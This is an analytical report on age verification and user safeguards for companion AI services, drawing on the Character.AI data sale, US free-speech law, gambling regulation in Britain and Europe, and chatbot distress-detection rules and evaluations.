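| Adults' conversations | Character.AI | Yes |
| Conversations of known minors | Character.AI | No, under the terms announced in December |
| Risk scores of flagged users | Character.AI | Yes, according to the states' objection; the company has announced an exception only for minors |
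| AI models | Character.AI | Yes |

The age-check records seem to have caused no trouble in this case. According to PiunikaWeb, Character.AI first predicts a user's age and sends users to Persona only if they want to overturn a prediction that they are under 18. Most users therefore never had to submit a selfie or document. This is some evidence that using a separate provider can keep identity images out of a failed company's assets, though it doesn't show how safe the provider is.

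The main problem is the chat logs, which would have existed without any age gate. A companion's memory depends on them, so the company can't just delete them after a week. Users may value them too. An adult who is attached to a character may want the new owner to have the full record, because otherwise the character will forget her. Another may be horrified that a company owned by an investment firm is buying what he told his companion. The fairest solution would be to ask each user before the transfer, but the November contract was meant to avoid that.

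Age assurance gave minors some protection here, because Character.AI can withhold only the accounts it knows belong to minors. If a 15-year-old passed as an adult, her conversations will go to the buyer along with the adults'. Like several features of ChatGPT for Teens, the exception protects minors from something that adults also have good reason to fear. For example, a 40-year-old man who described his suicidal thoughts to a chatbot therapist did not expect those conversations to be sold either.

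Withholding the chats may not remove what the models learned from them. Jones points out that Character.AI trains its models on users' conversations, and that models can retain personal information, which can sometimes be extracted. Jones wants the court to delay the sale of the data and models until someone has examined the company's records of where its training data came from. Other cases have gone further. In 2022, for example, the Federal Trade Commission's case against the weight-loss company WW International ended in an order to destroy any models built on data from children under 13. Nobody has shown that a teenager's secrets can be recovered from Character.AI's models, but a promise to exclude minors' accounts doesn't rule that out.

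### The US constitutional position

American law treats the burden on adults mainly as a question of free speech. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening much more speech than it needs to. The dissenting justices wanted strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because it requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it.

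The majority chose its test based on the kind of material. Minors have no constitutional right to see material that is obscene for people of their age, so a state may keep it from them. The majority reasoned that this power includes asking for proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. The same reasoning could apply to a companion app devoted to sexual roleplay.

Extending it to a chatbot that says "I missed you today" is much harder, because minors have a right to most speech that isn't sexual. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children and refused to let states create new categories of speech to keep from them. If affectionate conversation counts as protected speech, a law that singles it out would probably face strict scrutiny. An age check for adults would then burden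 speech that everyone has a right to, including the minors it excludes.

A state could reply that it is regulating the design of a product. In the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, a federal judge said in 2025 that she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. The case settled before a higher court could consider this question. Even if a chatbot has no rights of its own, its users may have a right to hear what it produces and to write to it.

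The 2026 rulings on social media laws were mixed. In February a federal judge temporarily blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day for users under 16, finding that the free-speech challenge to it would probably succeed, according to *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit* (Kalau, 2026). In June another judge blocked Nebraska's age verification and parental consent rules because they probably violated the rights of both users and companies. The judge let stand a requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

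States have also won in court. In June a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. Techdirt, a blog that opposes such laws, blames the decision on "moral panic" in *Netchoice stories*. In August a judge refused to block California's law on addictive feeds, reasoning that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not protected speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

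The Ohio decision carries the most weight because it comes from an appeals court, but it binds only the states in that court's region. The Californian reasoning would help a state defend a companion law if judges saw a chatbot's flattery as a reflection of the user. But the comparison is far from perfect, because a chatbot composes new sentences while a feed only arranges other people's posts. No court appears to have ruled on an age-check law for chatbots, and New York's is likely to be among the first tested.

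### Credentials, deletion and the comparison with alcohol

Age checks can use credentials designed to keep anyone from linking a user's identity to a conversation. Persona (2026) describes one such credential, Relay, which hides the website from Persona and the user's identity from the website. The description is the company's own, but the approach is sound, and a service that used it would know no more about an adult's identity than before. Relay doesn't help people who can't get the credential, and it doesn't change what the service learns from the conversations themselves.

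Deleting documents promptly also greatly reduces how many a thief can steal. Suppose adults submit 472,500 documents to a provider over a year, at an even rate. If the provider deletes each one after seven days, a thief who breaks in at the end of the year will find about 9,000. If it keeps them all, the thief will find all 472,500. The Discord breach shows why a duty to delete must cover everyone who handles an appeal, including the help desk.

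Adults will tolerate proving their age when they see a reason for it, as they do with alcohol and gambling. Shops that sell alcohol ask only customers who look young, and the shop assistant glances at a driving licence and hands it back. An online casino may keep identity records for years, and it knows a lot about a customer's losses. But neither business usually holds a record of customers' intimate conversations, as a companion service can. The comparison therefore justifies asking for proof of age, but not keeping those conversations with no limit on who may buy them.

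An age check would add little to the privacy risk companion users already run if it used a credential, deleted its data quickly and offered a choice of methods. The remaining objection is to the chat logs, and abandoning age gates would not address it. Adults on Character.AI would gain more from a right to delete their conversations that still applied after a sale than from the removal of its age check.

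Age inference is the exception, because it draws the company further into its users' conversations and habits.

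## What gambling regulation shows about age limits and harm detection

Gambling regulators have long used an age limit alongside safeguards for adults at risk. In Britain few children gamble on licensed websites, yet between 1.0 and 1.5 million adults have a gambling problem, according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026). Some adults bet less because of safeguards, but researchers have rarely measured whether those adults are better off.

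### Age checks in Britain and where children gamble

Since 2019, online operators in Britain have had to verify a customer's age before letting them deposit money or gamble. A new customer usually gives a name, address and date of birth, which the operator compares with official or financial records. Anyone whose details don't match has to send a document. When the National Lottery raised its minimum age in 2021, it planned to have the credit reference company Experian check new online accounts, according to Gaming Intelligence. For in-person gambling, staff must check the age of anyone who looks under 25. The regulator, the Gambling Commission, raised that threshold from 21.

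The Commission's latest survey covered 3,867 pupils aged 11 to 17, who answered in class between January and June 2026. *Fewer British Teenagers Are Gambling With Their Own Money, UKGC Survey Finds* (Mullan, 2026) reports what they had spent their own money on in the previous year.

| Activity | Share of pupils |
|---|---|
| Any gambling | 26% |
| Arcade machines, such as penny pushers and claw grabs | 19% |
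| Bets with friends or family | 11% |
| Card games for money | 5% |
| Any age-restricted gambling | 5% |

Most of this gambling happens where no age limit applies. Among pupils, 7% had gambled online, including 3% on a betting site and 3% on a casino site. Of those who had used such sites, 29% said they had played on a parent's account with permission and 8% without it. An age check at sign-up cannot prevent this, because the account belongs to an adult. The *Gambling Policy and Research Unit Synthesis report* (Collerton, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), which summarises four years of British research, also reports that young people described borrowed logins, fake IDs and unregulated products.

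Bjoerck (2026), in *Fact or fantasy?*, reports that industry analysts doubt some of the survey's numbers. The industry would like lower figures, but some of the answers are inconsistent. Some pupils said that advertising had prompted them to gamble but reported no gambling anywhere else in the survey. Unreliable answers matter most for rare outcomes. The survey classed 0.9% of pupils as problem gamblers, which is about 35 children. If 20 of them were joking, the true figure would be about 0.4%.

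Even if the 0.9% figure is taken at face value, only about 50,000 of the roughly 5.5 million people of this age in Britain have a gambling problem. Minors would then make up 3% to 5% of everyone with a gambling problem. This is a crude estimate of m, the share of harm that falls on minors, because children and adults answer different questionnaires. It also comes from a country that already has an age limit, so it doesn't measure how much harm minors would suffer without one. But it does mean that better age checks could prevent little of the remaining harm.

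### What happened when the legal age rose

The best natural experiment is Finland, which raised the minimum age for gambling from 15 to 18 in October 2010 and applied the new limit to slot machines from July 2011. Before the change, 87% of the boys and 54% of the girls surveyed had played slot machines, according to iGB Affiliate's *Underage gambling in Finland still prevalent despite minimum age increase in 2011* (2024). By 2024 the figures were 25% and 6%.

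These falls are very large, but there was no comparison group and the two surveys were 13 years apart. The share for both sexes combined fell from 24% in 2019 to 16% in 2024, long after the law took effect, so something else was probably reducing slot play too. National school surveys of 14- to 16-year-olds also recorded a significant drop in gambling after the change, which makes it more likely that the law had some effect. Antti Koivula, a Finnish gambling lawyer, thinks the more important finding is that underage gambling is still common. He has a point, since a quarter of boys still play slots despite the age limit.

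There is less evidence on harm. *Raising the legal gambling age in Finland* compares 2,984 people who had gambled in the year before a 2011 survey with 2,326 who had done so before a 2014 survey. Both surveys measured problem gambling with the Lie/Bet test, which has one question about lying about gambling and one about feeling a need to bet more and more. Problem gambling differed significantly between age groups in 2011 but not in 2014. We would expect the gap to narrow if the higher limit protected young people, but a gap of the same size could also have lost statistical significance because the 2014 sample was smaller. The study also leaves out people who didn't gamble at all because of the law, and they may have benefited most from it.

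Britain raised the minimum age for National Lottery games from 16 to 18 in April 2021. In the UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the minimum age* (2020), the minister described the lottery as a low-risk product that many people play a little. The University of Warwick's *Problem gamblers report high rates of gambling legally as children* describes a survey of 1,057 adult gamblers. Those who remembered gambling legally as children were more likely to have a gambling disorder, and the link was particularly strong for lottery products. But people with a gambling problem may remember their early gambling better, and whatever drew them to gambling as children may also have caused the later problem.

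Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the lottery change. The Commission's youth survey can't substitute for one, because Mullan's comparison starts in 2022, after the age had risen, and most of the pupils are too young to have bought a ticket under the old rule. Researchers could have compared 16- and 17-year-olds with 18- and 19-year-olds before and after April 2021.

### Why gambling is easier to police than a free chatbot

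Online gambling requires payment, usually from a card or bank account in someone's name. A child therefore has to get past the age check, find a way to pay and withdraw any winnings without attracting attention. Operators also need a licence, which the regulator can take away. Banks can recognise payments to gambling companies by the merchant category code, a number that identifies the type of business.

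A 14-year-old may need only an email address to open an account with a free chatbot, and the company has no commercial reason to learn her real name. Companion apps that charge a subscription are closer to gambling sites, but an age check on paying customers would miss everyone who uses the free version.

Even strong age checks protect children only from the products the law covers. Loot boxes are virtual packages in video games that players buy without knowing what is inside. In the 2026 survey, 22% of pupils had opened them with their own money, more than four times the share who had spent money on age-restricted gambling in the past year. In a House of Lords exchange reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the government minister Baroness Twycross explained that loot boxes are not legally gambling because players cannot turn their purchases back into money. Lord Butler called them highly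 addictive to children and said the industry was not applying its own rules effectively.

Young people interviewed for the Gambling Commission had often picked up the language and habits of gambling before they turned 18, partly through activities such as loot boxes and private bets. The interviews show how children can have an experience similar to gambling through activities that aren't called gambling, though interviews can't establish whether loot boxes lead to gambling problems. Something similar happens when a general assistant becomes a friend without anyone calling it a companion.

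Unlicensed websites are another gap because they may not check anyone's age. The House of Lords Library (2026) reports that the government has set up a taskforce on illegal gambling and is consulting on a ban on advertising and sponsorship by unlicensed operators.

### From play data to a phone call

The Gambling Commission also requires British operators to identify adult customers at risk of harm and to act. Operators identify them by markers of harm, patterns in a customer's account that tend to accompany a gambling problem.

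*Limit-setting in online gambling* explains that an operator can record each customer's stakes, deposits, time spent gambling, wins and losses. Software then searches these records for possible signs of harm, such as rising deposits, repeated deposits after losses, play in the middle of the night or cancelled withdrawals. It compares them with a fixed threshold or with the customer's own past behaviour. Depending on how serious the signs are, the operator may send a message, telephone the customer, impose a limit or close the account. It should then check whether the customer's gambling changed.

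*Responsible Gambling Telephone Intervention to High-Risk Gamblers* describes how Svenska Spel, Sweden's state-owned gambling operator, contacts customers who lose a lot of money or take a self-test that indicates a problem. One of two or three full-time employees telephones the customer and may suggest a spending limit, a time limit or self-exclusion from the company's own games or through the national register.

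Dutch rules set a fixed monthly threshold for net deposits (money paid in minus money withdrawn) of €700 for players aged 24 or over and €300 for younger adults. If a 22-year-old deposits €250, withdraws €50 and then deposits another €150, her net deposits are €350, so the operator should normally block further deposits until the end of the month. It can lift the block if it has reason to believe that she can afford her losses.

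The exception is necessary because a marker only suggests harm. A surgeon may lose €800 without noticing, while a student who loses €250 may be unable to pay the rent. Even loss limits, which are meant as a safeguard, can serve as a marker. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* shows that Norwegian players who set themselves higher ones in 2021 tended to gamble more intensively and at greater risk in 2023.

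### Calls and messages in randomised trials

The strongest evidence that an operator can help comes from Norway. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial by Norsk Tipping, the state-owned gambling company. The researchers took 3,009 people from the 0.5% of customers who had lost the most in the previous year and matched them in groups of three by sex, age and losses. They randomly assigned one person in each group to a phone call, one to a letter and one to no contact.

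The callers told customers they were among those who had lost the most, asked them to estimate their losses for the year and offered to tell them the real figure. They then encouraged customers to think about their gambling and helped them set limits if they wished. The average call lasted six minutes.

Jonsson and colleagues measured theoretical loss, which is the amount staked multiplied by the share of stakes that the game keeps. If a slot machine keeps 7% of stakes, £100 in bets counts as a £7 loss whether the player wins or loses, which removes the effect of luck. Over 12 months, theoretical loss fell by 30% after a call, 13% after a letter and 7% with no contact.

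These figures cover only the 596 groups of three in which both the call and the letter reached the right person. Staff reached 633 of the 1,003 people they were supposed to call. If the people they didn't reach cut their losses by 7%, like the control group, the average fall among everyone assigned to a call would be about 22%. That is 15 points more than with no contact, which is still a large effect for a six-minute conversation.

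The call worked better than the letter for heavy casino players but not for heavy lottery players. The staff rated 58% of the casino group and 26% of the lottery group as ready to change by the end of the call. The trial did not measure debt, distress, family conflict or gambling with other companies. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, a later Swedish study, notes that there has been little research on such calls and that the Norwegian results need replication.

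Automated messages have smaller effects. Collerton and colleagues tested monthly activity statements, which summarise what a person has bet, with more than 5,400 people in a simulated gambling game. The best version reduced the average amount bet per round from £3.00 to £2.79, or 7%. But when the team and a major bank sent real customers messages about gambling tools, people engaged with the messages without changing their behaviour. The researchers suspect the tools were too much trouble to set up.

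Averages can also hide differences between groups. In another of the team's trials, a message asking people to reflect on their gambling made women more likely to take a protective step but had no significant effect on men. In the team's test of two designs for a banking tool, people at higher risk did better when the bank offered only a complete block on gambling payments, while people at lower risk did better when they could choose between a block and a spending limit.

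### Self-exclusion through GAMSTOP

GAMSTOP lets people bar themselves from every licensed gambling website in Britain with one registration. They choose a period of six months, one year or five years, and operators must refuse anyone whose details match the register. Gamstop (2026) reported in July that 614,738 people were on it, more than half of them for five years. Registrations in the first half of the year were 16% higher than a year earlier. Under-25s now account for nearly a third of self-exclusions.

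That is a lot of people compared with the 1.0 to 1.5 million adults who have a gambling problem, though the two groups only partly overlap. It shows that many adults will accept a strict safeguard if they can choose it themselves.

In an Ipsos evaluation of GAMSTOP, the UK self-exclusion scheme, users reported that gambling did much less damage to their relationships, finances and health after they signed up, and 74% were satisfied with the scheme (Gamstop, 2024). Unlike most gambling research, this evaluation asked about harm. But it had no comparison group, and people often register when things are at their worst, so some would have improved anyway. Users also said that GAMSTOP was an effective barrier but did not stop the urge to gamble, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK Gamstop self-exclusion scheme*.

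According to a Gamstop newsletter, 8% of more than 4,600 users in the evaluation had gambled on unlicensed or illegal sites. The real share may be higher, since people may not want to admit it. Some of these sites target people who have asked for protection by advertising themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos" (SBC News, *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market*, 2025).

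Other tools can cover part of this gap. Most British banks let customers block gambling payments on a card, often with a 48- or 72-hour delay before they can undo the block. The block fails if a gambling company uses the wrong merchant code, and it can't stop someone from betting with cash. The TalkBanStop partnership combines counselling, GAMSTOP and software that blocks gambling sites on a person's devices. GamCare's *TalkBanStop Evaluation Report* (2026) concludes that the combination works, but GamCare runs part of the programme, and the evaluation relied heavily on what users thought had changed.

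### Limits that players choose and limits that regulators impose

Few gamblers use voluntary limits. Collerton and colleagues cite an estimate that 8% of customers use tools such as financial limits. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a review, describes a study of almost 50,000 players in which only 1.31% used them. Heavy gamblers who set a limit cut their spending more than those who didn't, but they may already have wanted to cut down. Reminders lead few additional people to set limits. In an Australian study of about 25,000 people, 0.71% of those who received a message set a limit, compared with 0.08% of those who didn't.

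The design of the tool matters more once someone decides to use it. In a trial with the betting company bet365, customers set limits about 45% lower when the form did not show them high suggested amounts. Since June 2026, all online operators in Britain have had to offer a deposit limit based only on what a customer pays in. But a voluntary limit can fail if the person loses self-control. One gambler interviewed for *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences* described setting a limit with good intentions and raising it about a month later.

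Compulsory limits affect far more people. The Dutch thresholds took effect in October 2024, along with a rule that players who want a high deposit limit must contact the operator. In *Measurement of effects on online gambling* (2026), the Dutch regulator, Kansspelautoriteit, compared the months before and after these changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly loss per account | €116 | €81 |
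| Accounts that lost more than €1,000 in a month | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Share of operators' revenue from those accounts | 74% | 21% |
| Players whose net deposits exceeded the threshold | 9.7% | 2.2% (March 2025) |
| Monthly searches for illegal gambling sites | 765,000 | 941,000 |

Large losses fell as soon as the rules took effect, so the rules are the most likely cause. But the data cover accounts, not people. Players had about 2.5 accounts each, and someone who reached the threshold on one site could keep gambling on another. The average number of accounts per player hardly changed, so most people did not switch sites this way, though the heaviest gamblers may have. Michel Groothuizen, who chairs the regulator, has discussed a single limit across all licensed sites. In Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling*, he acknowledges that this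 would not stop players from moving to illegal sites.

It is unclear how many players have already moved to illegal sites. In early 2025, 93% of players visited only legal sites. But Public Gaming's *Dutch gambling operators concerned as regulator reports rise in black market activity* (2025) cites an estimate that legal sites received only half of the money in the second half of 2024. Both could be true if the few players who use illegal sites lose very large amounts there. The money estimate is less reliable, because the regulator was still developing its method and later said it could not yet calculate the share. If the heaviest gamblers did leave, the figures for legal sites make the rules look more successful than they were.

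Sweden and Norway show that the effect of a gambling limit depends heavily on whether players have an alternative. Sweden imposed a weekly deposit limit during the pandemic. *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* reports that many heavy gamblers who reached it at one operator went on to gamble at others, and that this was particularly common among those at risk. Norway has a loss limit that covers all games from Norsk Tipping, which has a monopoly on most legal gambling. Very few of the 2,352 customers surveyed in *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* said they had played elsewhere after reaching their limit.

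### British stake limits and financial checks

Britain limited bets on online slot games to £5 per spin for all adults on 9 April 2025, then lowered the limit to £2 for those aged 18 to 24 on 21 May 2025, according to the Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance*. The government chose slots because they can lead to large losses, long sessions and binges, as it explained in *New £2 maximum stake for under 25s playing online slots*. The lower limit protects young adults without excluding them, which an age gate at 18 does not do.

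Total losses have continued to rise. Online casino revenue, which is what players lose, grew by 14.8% to £5.7 billion in the year to March 2026 (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*). *UK Online Gambling Yield Rises 7% to £1.55 Billion in Q1 2026* (AlienWP, 2026) reports that slots revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was £773 million, up 12% from the same quarter a year earlier, before the limits. Sessions of more than an hour fell by 12% over the same period, but the total number of sessions rose by 18%, so some people may have split their play into shorter sessions.

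The same figures suggest why the limits had so little effect on revenue. Players made 25.1 billion spins, so they lost about 3p per spin. If slots keep 5% of stakes, the average stake was about 60p, far below either limit. Only a small minority of spins can have been affected, though these may include many of the most harmful ones. Losses might also have grown faster without the limits.

A better test of the lower limit would compare losses and debt among players just under and just over 25, but nobody appears to have published one. The group with the highest rate of gambling problems may also be just too old for the lower limit to apply. In a parliamentary debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a speaker said that men aged 25 to 34 were the most affected.

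Since February 2025, operators have also had to check public records for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy or unpaid court judgments, when a customer's net deposits exceed £150 in 30 days. The Commission also plans more detailed financial risk assessments for the highest spenders. It says these customers are two to five times as likely to have signs of debt problems on their records, according to a summary of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Letter from the Acting Chief Executive of the Gambling Commission* (2026). This supports using high spending as a marker, but it doesn't show that checking helps anyone. The Commission expects an official evaluation of the checks and the stake limits to produce its first findings by the end of 2026.

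### Operators' conflict of interest

All these safeguards depend on companies that profit from the customers they are supposed to protect. According to the same debate, a House of Lords committee found that 60% of the industry's profits came from 5% of customers, who either had a gambling problem or were at risk of one. On average, each of those customers produced about 28 times as much profit as each of the others. Before the Dutch rules changed, fewer than 4% of accounts produced about three quarters of operators' revenue.

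An operator that makes an effective phone call may lose one of its best customers. This conflict of interest probably helps explain why the best evidence for such calls comes from state-owned companies in Norway and Sweden. A private company could make the same call much less persuasively. Collerton and colleagues found that gambling websites displayed promotions prominently and made protective tools hard to find. They also mention reports of a gaming centre chain that tied staff bonuses to customers' losses. Regulators can reduce the conflict by setting a threshold and a required response, as the Dutch did, instead of leaving both to the operator.

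Companion AI companies that charge a flat subscription have a weaker version of this conflict, because someone who chats for six hours a day costs more to serve than someone who chats for ten minutes but pays the same. Attached users are less likely to cancel, though, and advertising or charges for extra messages would bring a company's incentives closer to a gambling operator's.

### How far the comparison with companion AI goes

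British gambling shows that underage use can be low under an age limit when companies know who their customers are and how they pay. Lawmakers could require companion AI companies to know the same things, but adults would lose more privacy than they do in gambling.

The safeguards for adults also rely on identity. GAMSTOP works because every licensed site can check a new customer's details against one register. A credential that proves only that someone is over 18 would not show whether that person had asked to be barred from all companion apps. Self-exclusion from a single app needs no shared register, but it would do little to stop the user from opening another.

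The comparison fails most clearly on measurement. An operator can calculate a customer's losses exactly, and a regulator can compare them with what the customer can afford. Emotional dependence has no comparable unit, and time spent is a poor substitute. A widower whose only conversation is 20 minutes a day with a companion may be more dependent than someone with friends nearby who roleplays for three hours as a hobby. Gambling losses are also limited by a person's money and credit, but someone can talk to a companion every night for years without reaching a point where a bank, landlord or spouse notices.

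The €700 gambling threshold is arbitrary, but it has a rough connection to harm because most people would struggle if they lost that much every month. Nobody knows of a similar number of hours or messages for companion use, so it is hard to say where a compulsory limit should be.

Wrongly blocking someone may also do more harm on a companion service than on a gambling site. The gambler misses some entertainment and probably saves money, while the companion user may lose comfort or someone to confide in, perhaps when they are distressed. This makes the softer gambling safeguards, such as a summary of past use or a conversation with a trained person, better models for companion AI than automatic blocks. Companion services also have information that gambling operators lack, because users often tell the chatbot how they feel.

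A companion AI company could copy the Norwegian trial almost exactly by randomly offering some of its heaviest users a call from a trained person and comparing the groups a year later. To improve on the trial, it would have to measure loneliness, distress and time with other people as well as app use, because someone who uses the app less could have recovered or could have lost their only source of support.

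## Detecting distress and dependence in conversation

Gambling operators look for markers of harm in what customers spend, and a companion service can look for them in what its users write. It can do this without knowing anyone's birth date, and it can respond to a 50-year-old who wants to die as readily as to a 15-year-old. The service must decide who counts as vulnerable, recognise those people in conversation, and respond in a way that leaves them better off.

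### What counts as vulnerability

Vulnerability can be a lasting trait, such as a learning disability, or a temporary state, such as grief. A product can also create it. Someone who was well when she downloaded a companion app may find six months later that she can't sleep without talking to it, and a rule that protects only people with certain traits would not cover her.

The EU's AI Act identifies vulnerable people mostly by their traits and circumstances. According to the law firm Wiggin, Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists examples including scams aimed at older people, predatory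 financial products aimed at people in poor areas, and unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play.

A lonely 45-year-old man fits none of these categories unless he is also poor or disabled, and the woman who became dependent on her companion doesn't fit them either. The Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques might help them more, because it doesn't require a particular vulnerability. According to Wiggin, the Commission's examples for that ban include chatbots that "exploit individual vulnerabilities to adopt unhealthy habits or engage in dangerous activities".

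Consumer law can define vulnerability more broadly. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects groups who are particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen that vulnerability. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority goes further and treats customers as vulnerable when their personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, which can include a bereavement or the loss of a job. Under that definition, a person's vulnerability can change within months. The definition suits companion AI better than a list of traits, but it means a company can't assess vulnerability only once, when the user signs up.

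Age is a much easier trigger for a law than vulnerability. A regulator that finds a 15-year-old on a banned app has most of the evidence it needs. Under Article 5(1)(b), it would have to prove a listed vulnerability, its exploitation, a material change in behaviour, and actual or likely harm. Even harm is hard to define. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the Commission, writing about the ban on manipulation, calls significant harm "nuanced and context dependent". But vulnerability is more closely tied to risk. A 45-year-old man who has told his companion that he wants to die is in more danger than a contented 17-year-old who uses the app for fantasy roleplay.

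### From a message to a response

Detection usually starts with a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a message or conversation is to belong to a category such as suicidal intent. A plain statement of intent is easy to classify, but distress is harder to detect when the signs are spread across a conversation. For example, a student who wants help with an essay might mention over an hour that she isn't sleeping, has stopped eating lunch and no longer sees her friends. None of these remarks would cause much alarm alone.

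Some patterns appear only across separate conversations. To help ChatGPT recognise them, OpenAI uses a specialised model to write "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT can use later. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its internal tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across several conversations. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The notes cover self-harm and harm to others, but not dependence. New York's new limits on using minors' health information from earlier sessions might also prevent OpenAI from using the notes with teenagers there.

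Once the system flags a user, the company can respond in ways that range from mild to forceful. The chatbot can ask how the user is or give the number of a crisis line. A trained employee can read the conversation. The company can also alert someone the user knows, restrict the account or call the police.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an opt-in feature for adults that combines several of these steps. The user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, without a transcript.

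A system can match its response to a user's level of risk only if it can tell the levels apart. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, concludes that chatbots agree adequately with experts when the risk is very low or very high but consistently fail to distinguish the levels in between. This is a serious weakness because those intermediate levels are where it is hardest to choose between replying kindly and alerting another person.

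### What California and New York require

California and New York both require a crisis protocol for users of every age. The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) with New York's earlier companion AI law, enacted through *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Chatbots covered | Those that can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship | Those that simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and discussing personal matters |
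| What triggers the duty | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The same |
| Required response | A protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, including a referral to a crisis service | Reasonable efforts to detect and address the user's expressions, including a referral to a crisis service |
| Reporting | Protocol published online; yearly report to the state from July 2027 | None |
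| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

New York's definition is narrower because it covers only chatbots that do all three things on the list. A companion that waits for the user to mention feelings may fall outside it. The law also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general assistant could cite this exemption even if thousands of people confide in the assistant.

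California requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and to describe their protocols. The reports may not identify users, and the state will publish data from them. Operators must measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods qualify.

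The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. A company might report 50,000 because its users are unusually distressed, because its detector misses hardly anyone, or because it shows a hotline number to everyone who mentions death. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier draft of the bill that required counts of how often suicidal thoughts came up and regular audits by outsiders, both of which would have helped. The legislature removed both requirements before it passed the bill, so a company can comply with the reporting rule without anyone learning how many people its detector missed.

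### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users showed three kinds of warning sign, and its figures are the best known on distress among chatbot users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Per 100 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 |
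| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 |

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The figures come from OpenAI's own detection system, which wrongly counts some people and misses others. OpenAI warned that the figures might change materially as its methods improved. The suicide figure covers only explicit indicators, so it leaves out people who only hint. OpenAI gave no breakdown by age, which would have helped show how much of this distress affects minors.

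The estimate for attachment is probably the least certain. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations, but people seldom say so in a message. A user who says she prefers the chatbot to her friends could be dependent, joking or annoyed with her friends that day. Heavy use doesn't prove dependence either. California's and New York's crisis protocols don't cover dependence, so a company that detects it can decide how to respond.

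OpenAI trained its model to encourage users who show signs of emotional reliance on it to have contact with other people. After an update, the share of replies that met the company's standard rose from 50% to 97% in difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, and from 77% to 91% in those about suicide and self-harm. These are large gains, but OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test. The clinicians who helped evaluate the replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

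### Distress that emerges gradually

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the areas where the company's safeguards could fall short. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) looked for a related weakness by testing whether a chatbot that responds well to five worrying remarks in one message also responds well when the user makes them gradually.

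Researchers worked with three mental health support workers in London to write nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a simulated user asked for everyday help, such as what to cook, over 21 messages. The user also made five remarks relating to the problem, either all in the last message or one in every fifth message. Two of the support workers decided what the chatbot should do by the end, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside and addressing the user's safety.

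| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | At least suggested support, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |

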